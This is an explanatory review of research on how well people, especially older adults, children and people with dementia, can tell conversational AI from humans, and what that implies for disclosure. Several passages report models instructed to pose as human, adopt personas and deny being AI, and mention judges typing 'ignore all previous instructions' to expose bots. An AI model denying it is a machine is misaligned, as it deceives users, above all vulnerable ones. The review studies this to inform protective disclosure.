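# Vulnerable users' ability to tell AI from human, and what it means for disclosure design

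## What it takes to know that you are talking to a machine

Conversational AI systems are programs that converse with people in writing or speech. They include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants in phones and speakers, automated telephone agents, and companion chatbots, which companies build to sustain a personal relationship with the user. Most now run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to produce plausible replies. Social robots also have a body, and range from talking humanoids to PARO, a furry robot seal that care homes use with residents who have dementia.

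Because a chatbot's replies can pass for a person's, companies and lawmakers have turned to disclosure. Disclosure means any way of telling people that they are talking to a machine, such as a label on the screen, a spoken notice, a reminder every few hours, or a voice or body that is plainly artificial. It helps only if the person who receives it can use it. A four-year-old child, a man with Alzheimer's disease, or a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every night may not be able to. People can lose track of what they are talking to in several different ways, and what would help them depends on which of these has happened.

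### Four steps

Machine status is the fact that the other party is a machine and not a person (or, for a robot pet, not an animal). To keep track of it, someone has to work it out from cues in the conversation, the voice or the body (detection). She has to understand what kind of thing a machine is and what it cannot do or feel. She has to still know the machine status later in the conversation or the next day (retention). And she has to let this knowledge guide her feelings and actions.

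Four invented cases show how one step can fail while the others hold. A retired teacher takes a call about a missed delivery and does not detect that the friendly young man at the depot is a machine, though she would have understood at once if told. A four-year-old boy can repeat what his mother told him, that the voice in the kitchen speaker is a computer, but he does not understand what that means and asks whether the computer gets bored at night. A man with Alzheimer's disease understands when his daughter explains that the woman on his tablet is a program, but by the next morning he has forgotten and asks when the woman is coming to lunch. A widow who can explain how a chatbot works fails to apply that knowledge when she turns down a week at her sister's because the chatbot would be lonely.

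A notice would have saved the teacher from having to work out that the other party was a machine, but it would not help the widow, because she would agree that she was talking to one.

A failure of use occurs when a person acts, or suffers, because of a belief that she would reject if someone put it to her calmly. Many friendly acts toward machines involve no such failure. Someone who thanks a voice assistant typically does not believe that it appreciates the thanks, according to *The Re-Enchanting Machine* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people ascribe minds to AI.

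The law of England and Wales contains a similar list for decisions about matters such as treatment and money. Under *Persons who lack capacity*, the opening part of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people are unable to make a decision if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their choice. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* gives the example of anorexia nervosa to show how someone can understand information but be unable to use it. A person with the condition may understand the consequences of not eating but have a compulsion too strong to ignore. The Act also provides that someone who can retain information only for a short period may still be able to decide, because how long they need to retain it depends on the decision. How long someone needs to remember that a chatbot is a machine similarly depends on what they use it for. Someone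 who confides in one every evening for a year needs to know it each time, though they would hardly need to remember it when asking for bus times.

The analogy has limits. The Act starts from the point where someone has supplied the information, so nothing in it corresponds to detection. Forgetting that a seal is a robot also doesn't mean that a resident lacks legal capacity for anything.

### Measuring detection

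Detection is the step that experimenters can measure most exactly. Suppose a judge meets a hundred machines and a hundred people, one at a time, and calls each a machine or a person. Her hit rate is the share of the machines that she calls machines. Her false alarm rate is the share of the people that she calls machines. Her sensitivity, or d' ("d-prime"), is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

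where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives about 1, 16 percent about −1, and 2 percent about −2. A judge who merely guesses has equal rates and a d' of zero.

A judge with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms has a d' of about 2. A more trusting judge, who calls something a machine only when she is nearly certain, might have 50 percent hits and 2 percent false alarms, which also gives a d' of about 2. She can tell machines from people just as well as the first judge, but she misses half the machines, and her lower share of correct answers (74 percent against 84) would make her look less able. The two judges differ in response bias, a general leaning towards one answer. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, presents separating the ability to discriminate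 from response bias as the point of the framework, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for the common types of experiment.

Bias matters for disclosure because a campaign that warns pensioners about robot callers might only make them more suspicious of everyone. They would catch more machines but also hang up on more human callers, including relatives, without getting any better at telling machines from humans.

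A low d' does not explain why the judge failed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish a failure of encoding, where the text holds no cues to its origin, from a failure of readout, where the judge misses cues that are there. They showed each of 3,824 adults a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. Among those asked to pick out the machine's answer, d' fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Among those asked to pick out the human's, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27, not far from guessing. But a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors still sorted the GPT-5 pairs with 92.5 percent accuracy. People were therefore missing cues that were there, partly because they still treated length as a sign of a machine, which had worked for GPT-4 but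 did not work for GPT-5.

These were single written answers, not conversations, and neither model was told to imitate a person, so cues may be scarcer in other settings. Distinguishing absent cues from missed ones is still useful, because when there are no cues, everyone fails alike and only disclosure can help. When people miss cues that exist, some groups can be worse than others at noticing them, and practice might help. With GPT-5, for example, frequent chatbot users were better at picking out the machine's answer.

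### Believing, doubting and knowing

A judge who must choose between two answers cannot say that she doesn't know. Someone convinced that the machine is a person and someone who guessed can give the same wrong answer, and both answers count the same toward d'. Zhao and colleagues also asked their judges to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, which is one way to tell such people apart.

Someone who is wrongly convinced that a chatbot is human has no reason to ask anyone about it. Someone who is unsure may well ask the chatbot whether it is real, and an honest answer would settle the question, at least for the moment.

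A person can know that she is talking to a machine and still credit it with thoughts or feelings. Psychologists call this mind attribution. It is one part of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human qualities (looks and character as well as mind) to things that are not human. People often confuse mind attribution with the mistaken belief that the machine is a person, because both can produce the same remarks. A man who says "She really cares about me" may think that a woman is typing, or he may think that a program cares about him. To find out which, an interviewer has to ask him separately who or what is on the other end, how sure he is, and what he thinks it can feel.

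*The Re-Enchanting Machine* describes forms of mind attribution ranging from automatic reactions, such as thanking a speaker, through a deliberate "as if" stance, a considered belief that the system is conscious, and emotional attachment to it, to delusion, where a fixed and impairing belief about the AI forms part of a psychosis. It proposes practical signs for distinguishing them. For example, a person with an "as if" stance hedges, readily drops the pretence when challenged, and feels no distress on doing so. The paper acknowledges that people shift between these forms within a single conversation. It does not treat a considered belief in machine consciousness as an obvious error, since philosophers have not settled the matter. A label that reads "this is an AI" cannot correct such a belief, because the person who holds it already accepts that the system is an AI.

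### Which kind of mind, and whether it is alive

The kind of mind people attribute also matters. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked visitors to a website to compare 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single mental capacity, such as the ability to feel pain, or a single personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Across 2,399 surveys, the ratings of 18 capacities fell along two dimensions. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and personality. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, included self-control, memory, planning, communication and the recognition of emotions. The same character could rate very differently on the two dimensions. Respondents gave God, for example, a great deal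 of agency but little experience.

The two dimensions also correlated with different moral attitudes. Ratings of how much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful the respondent would find it to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. On this pattern, a user who credits a chatbot with agency might blame it for bad advice, while one who credits it with experience, like the widow who stays at home for her chatbot's sake, has a reason not to hurt it.

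Researchers disagree about the number of dimensions, and some count three. People also rate language models unevenly. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues asked American adults without AI expertise to rate the models' mental capacities from 1 to 7. Capacities like remembering and knowing averaged 4.68, while a group that included hunger, fear and joy averaged 1.66. It is less clear whether young children or people with dementia divide minds up in the same way. The respondents in the study by Gray and colleagues were 30 years old on average.

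People are unlikely to take a robot pet such as PARO for a person, but they might take it for an animal. That would be a mistaken animacy judgment, the judgment of whether something is alive. Animacy judgment is separate from mind attribution, since most people think a houseplant is alive but has no feelings. With robots, people can do the reverse and attribute a mind to something they don't consider alive. *The Re-Enchanting Machine* cites evidence that adults do not mistake robots for living things but, after some interaction, readily ascribe perception and psychological properties to them.

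Children have to learn what counts as alive. In the account that the same paper takes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, they first count everything active as alive, then go by movement, and adopt biological criteria at around nine or ten. On this account, the pace and endpoint vary between cultures. A robot seal that moves and responds to touch meets the earlier criteria. So a researcher who wants to know what a resident or a child makes of the seal has to ask whether it is alive and, separately, whether it likes being stroked.

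### Vulnerable at what, and when

European consumer law has traditionally treated vulnerability as a trait of particular groups. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive refers to a "clearly identifiable group" of consumers who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that this puts too much weight on personal traits and too little on circumstances, including how a seller's technology affects the consumer. They quote 2016 European Commission guidance that "a consumer can be vulnerable in one situation but not in others", and add that such vulnerability may be brief, intermittent or lasting.

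A person's ability to tell that they are talking to a machine may vary with the setting and the time. A woman of 78 with poor hearing may spot a chatbot on her bank's website, where she can reread each reply, but miss one on the telephone, where she hears each reply only once. A man may laugh at his companion chatbot over breakfast and plead with it at midnight after bad news. Clinicians already allow for such changes when they assess mental capacity, which the GMC's guidance for British doctors, *Circumstances that affect the decision-making process (part 3 of 4)*, describes as "decision-specific and time-specific". *Common obstacles challenges and barriers*, guidance from the English health trust Mersey Care, notes that a person with dementia may do better in the morning and worse as the day goes on. The Code of Practice lists distress after a death or shock among the temporary causes of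 reduced capacity, alongside severe pain and medication. An experiment that tests people only once, in the morning, when they are rested and in a quiet room, may therefore overestimate how well they can recognise a machine at other times.

Group labels also do some harm. In *Vulnerability, ageism, and health*, Langmann (2022) objects to calling older adults vulnerable as a group, because they differ enormously from one another and the label invites overprotection. In one survey across the European Union that Langmann cites, about 45 percent of people aged 75 or over had limitations in coping with everyday life, so a majority did not. Helberger and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that if everybody is called vulnerable, the word no longer picks out the people who most need help. It is probably sensible to keep the group labels but read them as statements about odds. Dementia, for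 example, makes people more likely to forget what they have been told, but a particular person with dementia may still remember it.

### Do different groups fail at different steps?

One hypothesis is that vulnerable groups have trouble at different steps. Older adults would fall behind mainly in detecting a machine, especially by voice, young children in understanding what that means, people with dementia in remembering that they are talking to one, and lonely people in acting on what they know. If this is true, a single standard label suits almost none of them. An audibly artificial voice might help with detection, a better explanation with understanding, and a repeated reminder with remembering, but none of these would do much for someone who already knows the facts and doesn't act on them.

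The scheme may be too neat, and several findings would count against it. Weak attention and memory might impair people at every step, so that groups would differ in how badly they fail but hardly at all in where. People within a group might vary so much that knowing someone's group would predict almost nothing. Or a reminder might help lonely adults, who had not forgotten they were talking to a machine, as much as it helps people with dementia.

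A fair test would take the same people through all four steps and, at each later step, count failures only among those who had passed the previous one. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people with dementia understand an explanation of what a robot is, and 30 of those 60 still know it an hour later. The failure rate is then 40 percent for understanding and 50 percent for retention. It would be wrong to report a 70 percent failure rate for retention, because 40 of the 100 people never understood the explanation. The claim that dementia is mainly a problem of retention would look weak on these figures.

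Measurements are missing for several groups. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people between 18 and 70 who reported no psychiatric condition or dyslexia, so their detection figures don't cover children, adults over 70, or people who reported either condition.

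## Telling a model from a person by conversation alone

Any claim that older adults or children are unusually bad at detecting machines depends on how well adults in general do. Most of the evidence comes from versions of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a way of asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass for the human, and then says which is which. The test is useful here because it records whether people can tell the two apart, although philosophers still argue about what a pass shows about intelligence.

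### The three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026; preprint 2025) kept Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge talks to a human and a machine at once. The judge saw two chats side by side and knew that exactly one was with a machine. After at most five minutes, she had to pick the human, say how confident she was and give her reasons. The machines replied after a short delay that depended on message length. Participants took turns as judges and as the human in the chat. One sample was 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the other was 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

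The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. All three language models had instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona prompt, an instruction to play a human-like character, in this case an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50 percent.

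| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. If they had seen no difference between it and a person, they would have picked each about half the time, so they did notice a difference but misinterpreted it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done equally well if they, like the model, had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. Some judges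 picked ELIZA as the human because they thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 percent of its games, even though it was still told to pass as human. How well people detect a machine therefore depends heavily on how its operator sets it up. Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so a typical chatbot would probably win less often than the 73 percent GPT-4.5 achieved with it.

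The judges mostly made small talk (in 61 percent of games) or asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences (50 percent). Only 12 percent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models learn from text full of these topics. Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

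Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 205 new people from Prolific, this time with conversations fixed at fifteen minutes. The typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Because the model changed, these results can't show whether the extra time helped people against OpenAI's models. LLaMa allows a fairer comparison, since it had won 65 percent in the earlier Prolific sample. The longer chats may have helped a little, but a nine-point drop in samples of this size could easily be chance.

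### A machine that nobody announced

The judges in these games knew they were looking for a machine, whereas participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) believed they were chatting only with other participants. The researchers put 786 people into three-person text chats and gave each group ten minutes to rank items salvaged from a plane crash, settle a moral dilemma about a driverless car, or plot a film about an advanced AI. Some groups were entirely human, while others contained one or two AI agents with names like Kevin or Bob. The agents had instructions to write casually, make small mistakes and deny being an AI. Participants were asked only after the chat whether each teammate was human or AI, and they could answer "not sure".

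Participants judged AI teammates 685 times. They called them AI 217 times and human 358 times, and were not sure 110 times. They judged human teammates 887 times, calling them AI 245 times and giving "not sure" 147 times, which leaves 495 judgments of "human". The sensitivity then follows in three steps:

- hit rate = 217 / 685 = 0.317, and z(0.317) = −0.477
- false alarm rate = 245 / 887 = 0.276, and z(0.276) = −0.594
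- d' = −0.477 − (−0.594) = 0.117

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the result is consistent with guessing or, at most, a slight ability to tell AI from human. These rates count "not sure" as a failure to say "AI". Excluding those answers gives a d' of about 0.125, which makes no practical difference.

The participants were suspicious enough to call more than a quarter of their human teammates machines, but they relied on misleading cues. They tended to treat quick replies as a sign of AI, although reply speed was not a reliable clue in groups with one AI and two humans. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a human, but the AI agents wrote more conversationally than the people did. A statistical model that used features of the chats identified the AI in 95 percent of these mixed groups, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Zhao and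 colleagues found the same pattern with written answers, which contained cues that people missed.

Participants still rated the AI teammates slightly less human than the real ones, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The difference was reliable on average but evidently too small to help anyone tell whether a particular teammate was an AI.

### Why some judges do better

In other experiments people beat chance, sometimes by a wide margin. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) had 17 people and 19 AI agents chat in rooms of four for three minutes and then say who in the room was human. The people's answers were 72 percent accurate.

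The judges identified 66 percent of the humans, and half of those they labelled human were human. If the researchers scored each label separately, these numbers fit together only if about 28 percent of those judged were human. Someone who called everyone a machine would then have been right 72 percent of the time, the same as the judges. The judges still showed real skill, because they labelled 66 percent of the humans as human but only about 25 percent of the machines, which gives a d' of about 1.1. Di Maio and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which an answer counted only if it named every human in the room and no machine. It is unclear how that rule fits with their other figures.

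Experiments where the judge chooses between two candidates need a correction before their results can stand beside the others. A judge who sees a human and a machine together can compare them, so she will be right more often than an equally sensitive judge who meets them one at a time. If she has no general preference for one position over the other,

d' = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

For example, judges identified the human 77 percent of the time against ELIZA, which gives √2 × 0.73, or about 1.0. Zhao and colleagues did not apply the √2 correction to their GPT-5 values of 0.77 and 0.27. Dividing these by √2 gives roughly 0.5 and 0.2.

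| What people judged | How the machine was set up | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, five-minute chats (Jones and Bergen) | Persona | −0.9 |
| GPT-5, fifteen-minute chats (Jones and Bergen) | Persona | −0.3 |
| LLaMa-3.1, five-minute chats (Jones and Bergen) | Persona | −0.2 |
| AI teammates, ten-minute chats (Yan and colleagues) | Casual style, denies being an AI | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, written answers, "find the human" (Zhao and colleagues) | No instruction to imitate people | 0.2 |
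| GPT-5, written answers, "find the machine" (Zhao and colleagues) | No instruction to imitate people | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.5, five-minute chats (Jones and Bergen) | Told to pass as human, no persona | 0.5 |
| ELIZA, five-minute chats (Jones and Bergen) | Fixed rules | 1.0 |
| Small open models, three-minute group chats (Di Maio and colleagues) | Assigned personality | 1.1 |

The persona looks like the most important factor. It is the difference between the two GPT-4.5 rows, which come from the same experiment and pool of judges. However, a persona is not enough to make a clumsy model seem human. The agents in the study by Di Maio and colleagues also had personalities, but they ran on small models. Their messages were more than three times as long as the humans' average of 5.3 words, and they sent about three and a half times as many. The humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes as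 the agents. Thirteen of the 17 judges came from computing, which may also have helped them identify the agents.

The task somewhat affects how well people do. Differences in wording are easy to compare when two written answers to the same question appear side by side. People did better when asked to find the machine than when asked to find the human, even though identifying one of the two answers also identifies the other. Jones and Bergen asked their judges to find the human, which may have slightly lowered the judges' scores.

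Time seems to explain much less. The judges with only three minutes did best, and those with fifteen still failed against a persona.

The models tested in these experiments are also all getting old. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. People found its answers harder to detect than GPT-4's, so they may well do worse against current models.

### Reading a conversation and having one

People often read a chatbot's words without having talked to it, such as in the comments under a news story. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, called this a displaced Turing test. They took 500 transcripts from an earlier test, in which each judge had talked to one human or machine witness, and had 109 students judge 50 each. These readers were right 48.6 percent of the time, while the original judges had been right in 64.8 percent of the same conversations.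 Readers took the best version of GPT-4 for a human 78 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the original judges. They recognized actual humans as human only 58 percent of the time, but were still 85 percent accurate with ELIZA.

A live judge can follow up on an odd answer and see how long a reply takes. Someone reading the transcript can do neither and depends on the questions someone else asked. Readers may also read quickly, with little at stake. Part of the gap might come from who took part, since the live judges were recruited through social media and the readers were students earning course credit. Readers did worse on longer transcripts. Live judges could stop early once they felt sure, so short transcripts may contain more giveaways.

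In 2024, it looked plausible that transcripts hold too little information for people, or even machines, to tell a model from a person. Rathi and colleagues also ran an inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge, and GPT-4 got only 36 percent of the transcripts right.

The results in *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. The study used 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. The people who had held these conversations identified the human 54.6 percent of the time overall, 68.5 percent when the machine had no persona and 39.9 percent when it had one. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, reached 89.4 percent from the witnesses' messages alone, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. So the messages contained plenty of evidence about who had written them, and the live judges missed much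 of it. Asking questions probably gives live judges some help in finding clues they can recognise, but many other clues are statistical, and no ordinary reader would notice them.

Software also fails in some cases. GPTZero was only 59 percent accurate on ELIZA, a rule-based program whose text has none of the statistical traces of a language model. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, recognised ELIZA every time, but its accuracy fell from 96 percent to 59 percent when the other models had a persona.

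### Outside the laboratory

The judges in most of these experiments had a lot of help. In UC San Diego's article about the research, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones points out that the judges knew one witness was a human and the other an AI. They could also compare the AI with a real person, and their only task for five minutes was to work out which was which.

The retired teacher who takes a call about a missed delivery has no second caller to compare with the first and no particular reason to suspect anything, and she is thinking about her parcel. Most people would not type nonsense at a stranger or tell him to ignore his instructions in a normal conversation. Even in the three-party test, where judges had to identify the human, they asked a witness outright whether it was human in only 19 percent of games (and an operator can instruct a model to deny being an AI).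 Hager and colleagues note that people who suspect nothing ask fewer revealing questions, so the text of their conversations may contain fewer clues.

People also seem to tend to assume that the other party is human. Di Maio and colleagues describe an earlier online game, *Human or Not?*, whose players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 68 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent when the partner was a bot. These players were trying to spot bots, and people who aren't may never consider whether they are talking to one.

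The experiment by Yan and colleagues comes closest to this situation but doesn't fully reproduce it. Participants had no warning during the chat, but they then saw from the answer options that a teammate might have been an AI. Some of the 217 correct answers may therefore come from people who suspected nothing until they saw the question. It would be better to ask participants to describe each teammate in their own words before mentioning AI. The share who brought up a machine unprompted would be a much better estimate of how often unwarned people notice one.

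Laboratory tests may also underestimate people's ability to tell a model from a person. Many everyday chatbots make no attempt to pass as human. Jones and Bergen note that a model with no instructions would fail their test for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it was an AI. Someone who talks to the same chatbot for months also has far more evidence than fifteen minutes of messages can provide. And a person about to send money may take more care than a student who gets course credit whatever she answers. The results probably underestimate how well people can identify a bank's ordinary help chatbot, and overestimate how well they can identify a machine disguised to deceive them when they have no warning.

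### Who the judges were

The undergraduates in the three-party test averaged 21 years old, and the two Prolific samples averaged 39 and 41. The transcript readers were between 19 and 31. Yan and colleagues sought people aged 18 to 65, and only 24 of the 905 they enrolled were 65 or over. Nearly all these judges could use a chat website, follow written instructions and type quickly enough to keep up.

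None of these studies reports using young children or people with dementia as judges. Their results come from fairly young adults who are comfortable online, so they are little evidence of how well an 85-year-old woman or a six-year-old child can tell a model from a person.

Neither Jones and Bergen nor Yan and colleagues found that age consistently affected accuracy within the ranges they sampled, but these were weak tests. Each participant judged at most four pairs of witnesses in Jones and Bergen's study and two teammates in Yan and colleagues' study, too few to measure individual skill. Two judgments per person cannot really support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that detection was uniformly poor across participants.

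If ordinary adults already do no better than guessing against a model with a persona, another group has little room to do worse. An experiment comparing 30-year-olds with 80-year-olds on GPT-4.5 with its persona might therefore find no difference and wrongly suggest that age is irrelevant. A test using machines that younger adults can usually detect, such as a model without a persona, would be more informative.

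## Older adults: judging voices and text

Older adults without dementia seem to be worse than younger adults at recognising an artificial voice. There is no good evidence that they are worse at recognising a machine from its writing, although the studies of text have been too weak to rule it out. Some of the age difference with voices may come from how well people pick up prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech), which text lacks.

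### Recognising an artificial voice

The Toronto ageing research centre Baycrest (2023) announced that older adults appeared less able than younger ones to tell computer-generated speech from human speech, and might therefore be at higher risk of exploitation. Older adults in that research also noticed artificial speech less often when nobody had told them to expect it, a situation closer to an ordinary phone call than most detection experiments are.

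In *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, Herrmann and Cui (2025) looked for the cause. They recruited native English speakers born in the United States through a website for paid online tasks, and excluded anyone who reported a neurological disease or used a hearing aid. Participants listened to single sentences on headphones. Half the voices belonged to real people and half came from Google's Wavenet speech synthesiser, with speed and pitch adjusted to match. Participants typed each sentence and said whether the voice was human or computer-generated. Only sentences typed perfectly counted, so mishearing a word did not lower anyone's score.

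The gaps in the table are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. Cohen's d is different from d', which measures a judge's sensitivity.

| Experiment | Younger adults | Older adults | Gap in calling AI voices human | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58, aged 22–38 | 60, aged 54–79 | 0.69 | about 0.8 (converted from the reported statistics) |
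| Follow-up | 26, aged 21–36 | 27, aged 53–74 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Second | 75, aged 23–37 | 86, aged 55–79 | 1.02 | 1.00 |

These are large gaps. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, a gap of 1.00 means that a randomly chosen younger adult would outscore a randomly chosen older one about 76 percent of the time. The older adult would do better in the remaining quarter of pairs, so age is a poor guide to an individual's ability.

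The older adults called AI voices human more often than the younger adults did, but they did not call human voices human any more often, so they were not simply more trusting. In the first experiment, participants had to type the sentence before judging the voice, which might have been harder for older people. The gap remained in the follow-up, where participants judged the voice first, so a problem with memory does not explain it.

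The older groups had an average age of about 60 or 61, and nobody was over 79. All of them could complete an online experiment unaided. The results are therefore little evidence of how people of 85 would do, and they may well do worse.

### Why prosody might matter

High-frequency hearing loss does not seem to explain the age gap. Hearing loss usually affects frequencies above about 4 kHz first, and Wavenet speech has less detail than human speech in that range. If younger adults were relying on this detail, removing it should close the gap. Herrmann and Cui removed everything above 4 kHz for 56 of the 118 people in their first experiment, but the gap persisted and the filter had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Traditional telephone lines also cut off most high frequencies, so the gap probably persists on the phone.

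In the second experiment, participants also had to pick out spoken digits from background noise. Older adults did worse at this, but the scores predicted recognition of AI voices only weakly across the whole sample and not reliably within either age group.

A test of recognising emotion in speech better predicted how well people recognised AI voices. Participants heard an actress say sentences such as "Say the word back" in seven tones, including anger, fear and pleasant surprise. The words were neutral, so only her voice conveyed the emotion. Older adults were worse at naming the emotion (a gap of 0.61). People who named emotions well also tended to recognise AI voices well, even after Herrmann and Cui accounted for age group, hearing and experience with voice assistants. The same link appeared among the younger adults alone.

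This does not prove that weaker processing of prosody causes the problem. The test cannot separate hearing the tone from understanding the emotion, and attentive participants may have done better at both tasks. Age still predicted recognition of AI voices after the analysis controlled for emotion scores, so prosody is at most part of the explanation.

The results also don't rule out a role for serious hearing loss, because no hearing-aid users took part and the older group's average hearing was close to the clinically normal range. Milder loss may matter little, since *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) found that hard-of-hearing people matched hearing people at detecting deepfakes (AI-made imitations) when only the sound was fake. It also found that success on these clips depended on how much sound people could access.

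### Listening to a whole conversation

Single sentences leave out most of what happens in a conversation. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and reply aloud. They recorded volunteers talking to nine of these systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. In many conversations, the system had instructions to play a human role, such as a friend back from a holiday. Then 397 players of an online game listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

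Players recognised the speech-to-speech systems 84 percent of the time and real people 70 percent of the time, which gives a d' of about 1.5. They did worse with dialogues in which a speech synthesiser read a natural-sounding script (64 percent, or a d' of about 0.9). Both results are far better than judges achieved in text conversations with GPT-4.5 using a persona. Detailed ratings of the recordings suggest this is because the systems came close to people on logic and memory but fell short on rhythm, intonation, stress and emotional expression. If older adults pick up prosody less well, they will miss some of the best remaining clues.

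Younger players were more accurate than older ones. Players most familiar with AI were also more accurate than those least familiar with it, at 78.8 percent compared with 64.2 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than demographics, and suggest that younger people do better partly because they use AI more. But they compared players on one characteristic at a time, so they can't tell whether age still matters among people who are equally familiar with AI.

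Experienced players may also have scored higher partly because they were more willing to answer "machine". About two thirds of the judgments concerned a machine, so a player who gave that answer every time would have been right 67 percent of the time, more often than the least familiar group was.

The largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments of short clips from 1,768 players of a game and found no meaningful trend with age. However, it compared only ages 18 to 49, so it could not reveal a decline that starts in the fifties. In a 2021 version of the same game, accuracy did fall with age.

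### Judging written messages

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, describe earlier research on people aged 18 to 64 in which older German speakers were less likely to detect AI-generated audio. Age was not significantly related to how well people detected AI-generated text or images.

Written Turing tests have not shown an age difference either. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran a two-minute version, in which the partner was always an AI, and a five-minute version, in which the judge talked to a human and an AI side by side. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between age groups in either version (χ²(5) = 2.62, p = 0.76 for two minutes, and χ²(5) = 2.15, p = 0.83 for five).

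These tests could easily have missed a real difference. Each version ran with and without instructions to imitate a person, and each of the four groups had only 29 to 41 judges, spread over up to six age bands. If 16 of 20 younger judges and 12 of 20 older ones answered correctly, the gap would be 20 percentage points, but the chi-squared value would be only 1.9, well below the 3.84 needed for significance.

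The paper is also inconsistent about age. Its conclusion lists age as an influence on detection, although none of its tests supports this. It reports accuracy below 50 percent for both younger and older judges in a condition where 27 of 29 people were right. The chi-squared results are therefore weak evidence that age makes no difference, and the age percentages are best ignored.

The exit survey of the three-party Turing test also showed no consistent effect of age, but it included few older adults. According to Hager and colleagues, accuracy was not consistently related to knowledge of language models or how often people used chatbots either.

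The results of a small experiment with a robot suggest the opposite. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) asked 34 people aged 18 to 64 to ask a robot questions in a Barcelona laboratory and hand it a package. Either a person or GPT-4o-mini wrote the robot's replies, and the same synthetic voice read them out. Participants therefore could not judge by prosody and had to rely on wording and timing, much as they would in a written chat.

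Participants correctly identified the operator in 71 of 136 interactions, or 52 percent. They said "AI" 78 percent of the time when the operator was a model and 74 percent of the time when it was a person, which gives a d' of about 0.14. Accuracy tended to fall with age and rise with chatbot use, but Hriscu and colleagues chart these trends without reporting a significance test.

The age trend could easily be due to chance in which participants got which operator. Each participant dealt with the same kind of operator, either the model or a person, in all four interactions. Someone who couldn't tell the difference and always answered "AI" would have scored 100 percent with the model and zero with the person. If a few more of the older participants happened to get the human operator, accuracy would seem to fall with age.

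### Ratings of a machine that people know about

A person can find a voice very human while knowing that a computer produced it. Evidence that older adults find machines more human-like therefore does not show that they cannot detect machines, although researchers sometimes cite it as if it did.

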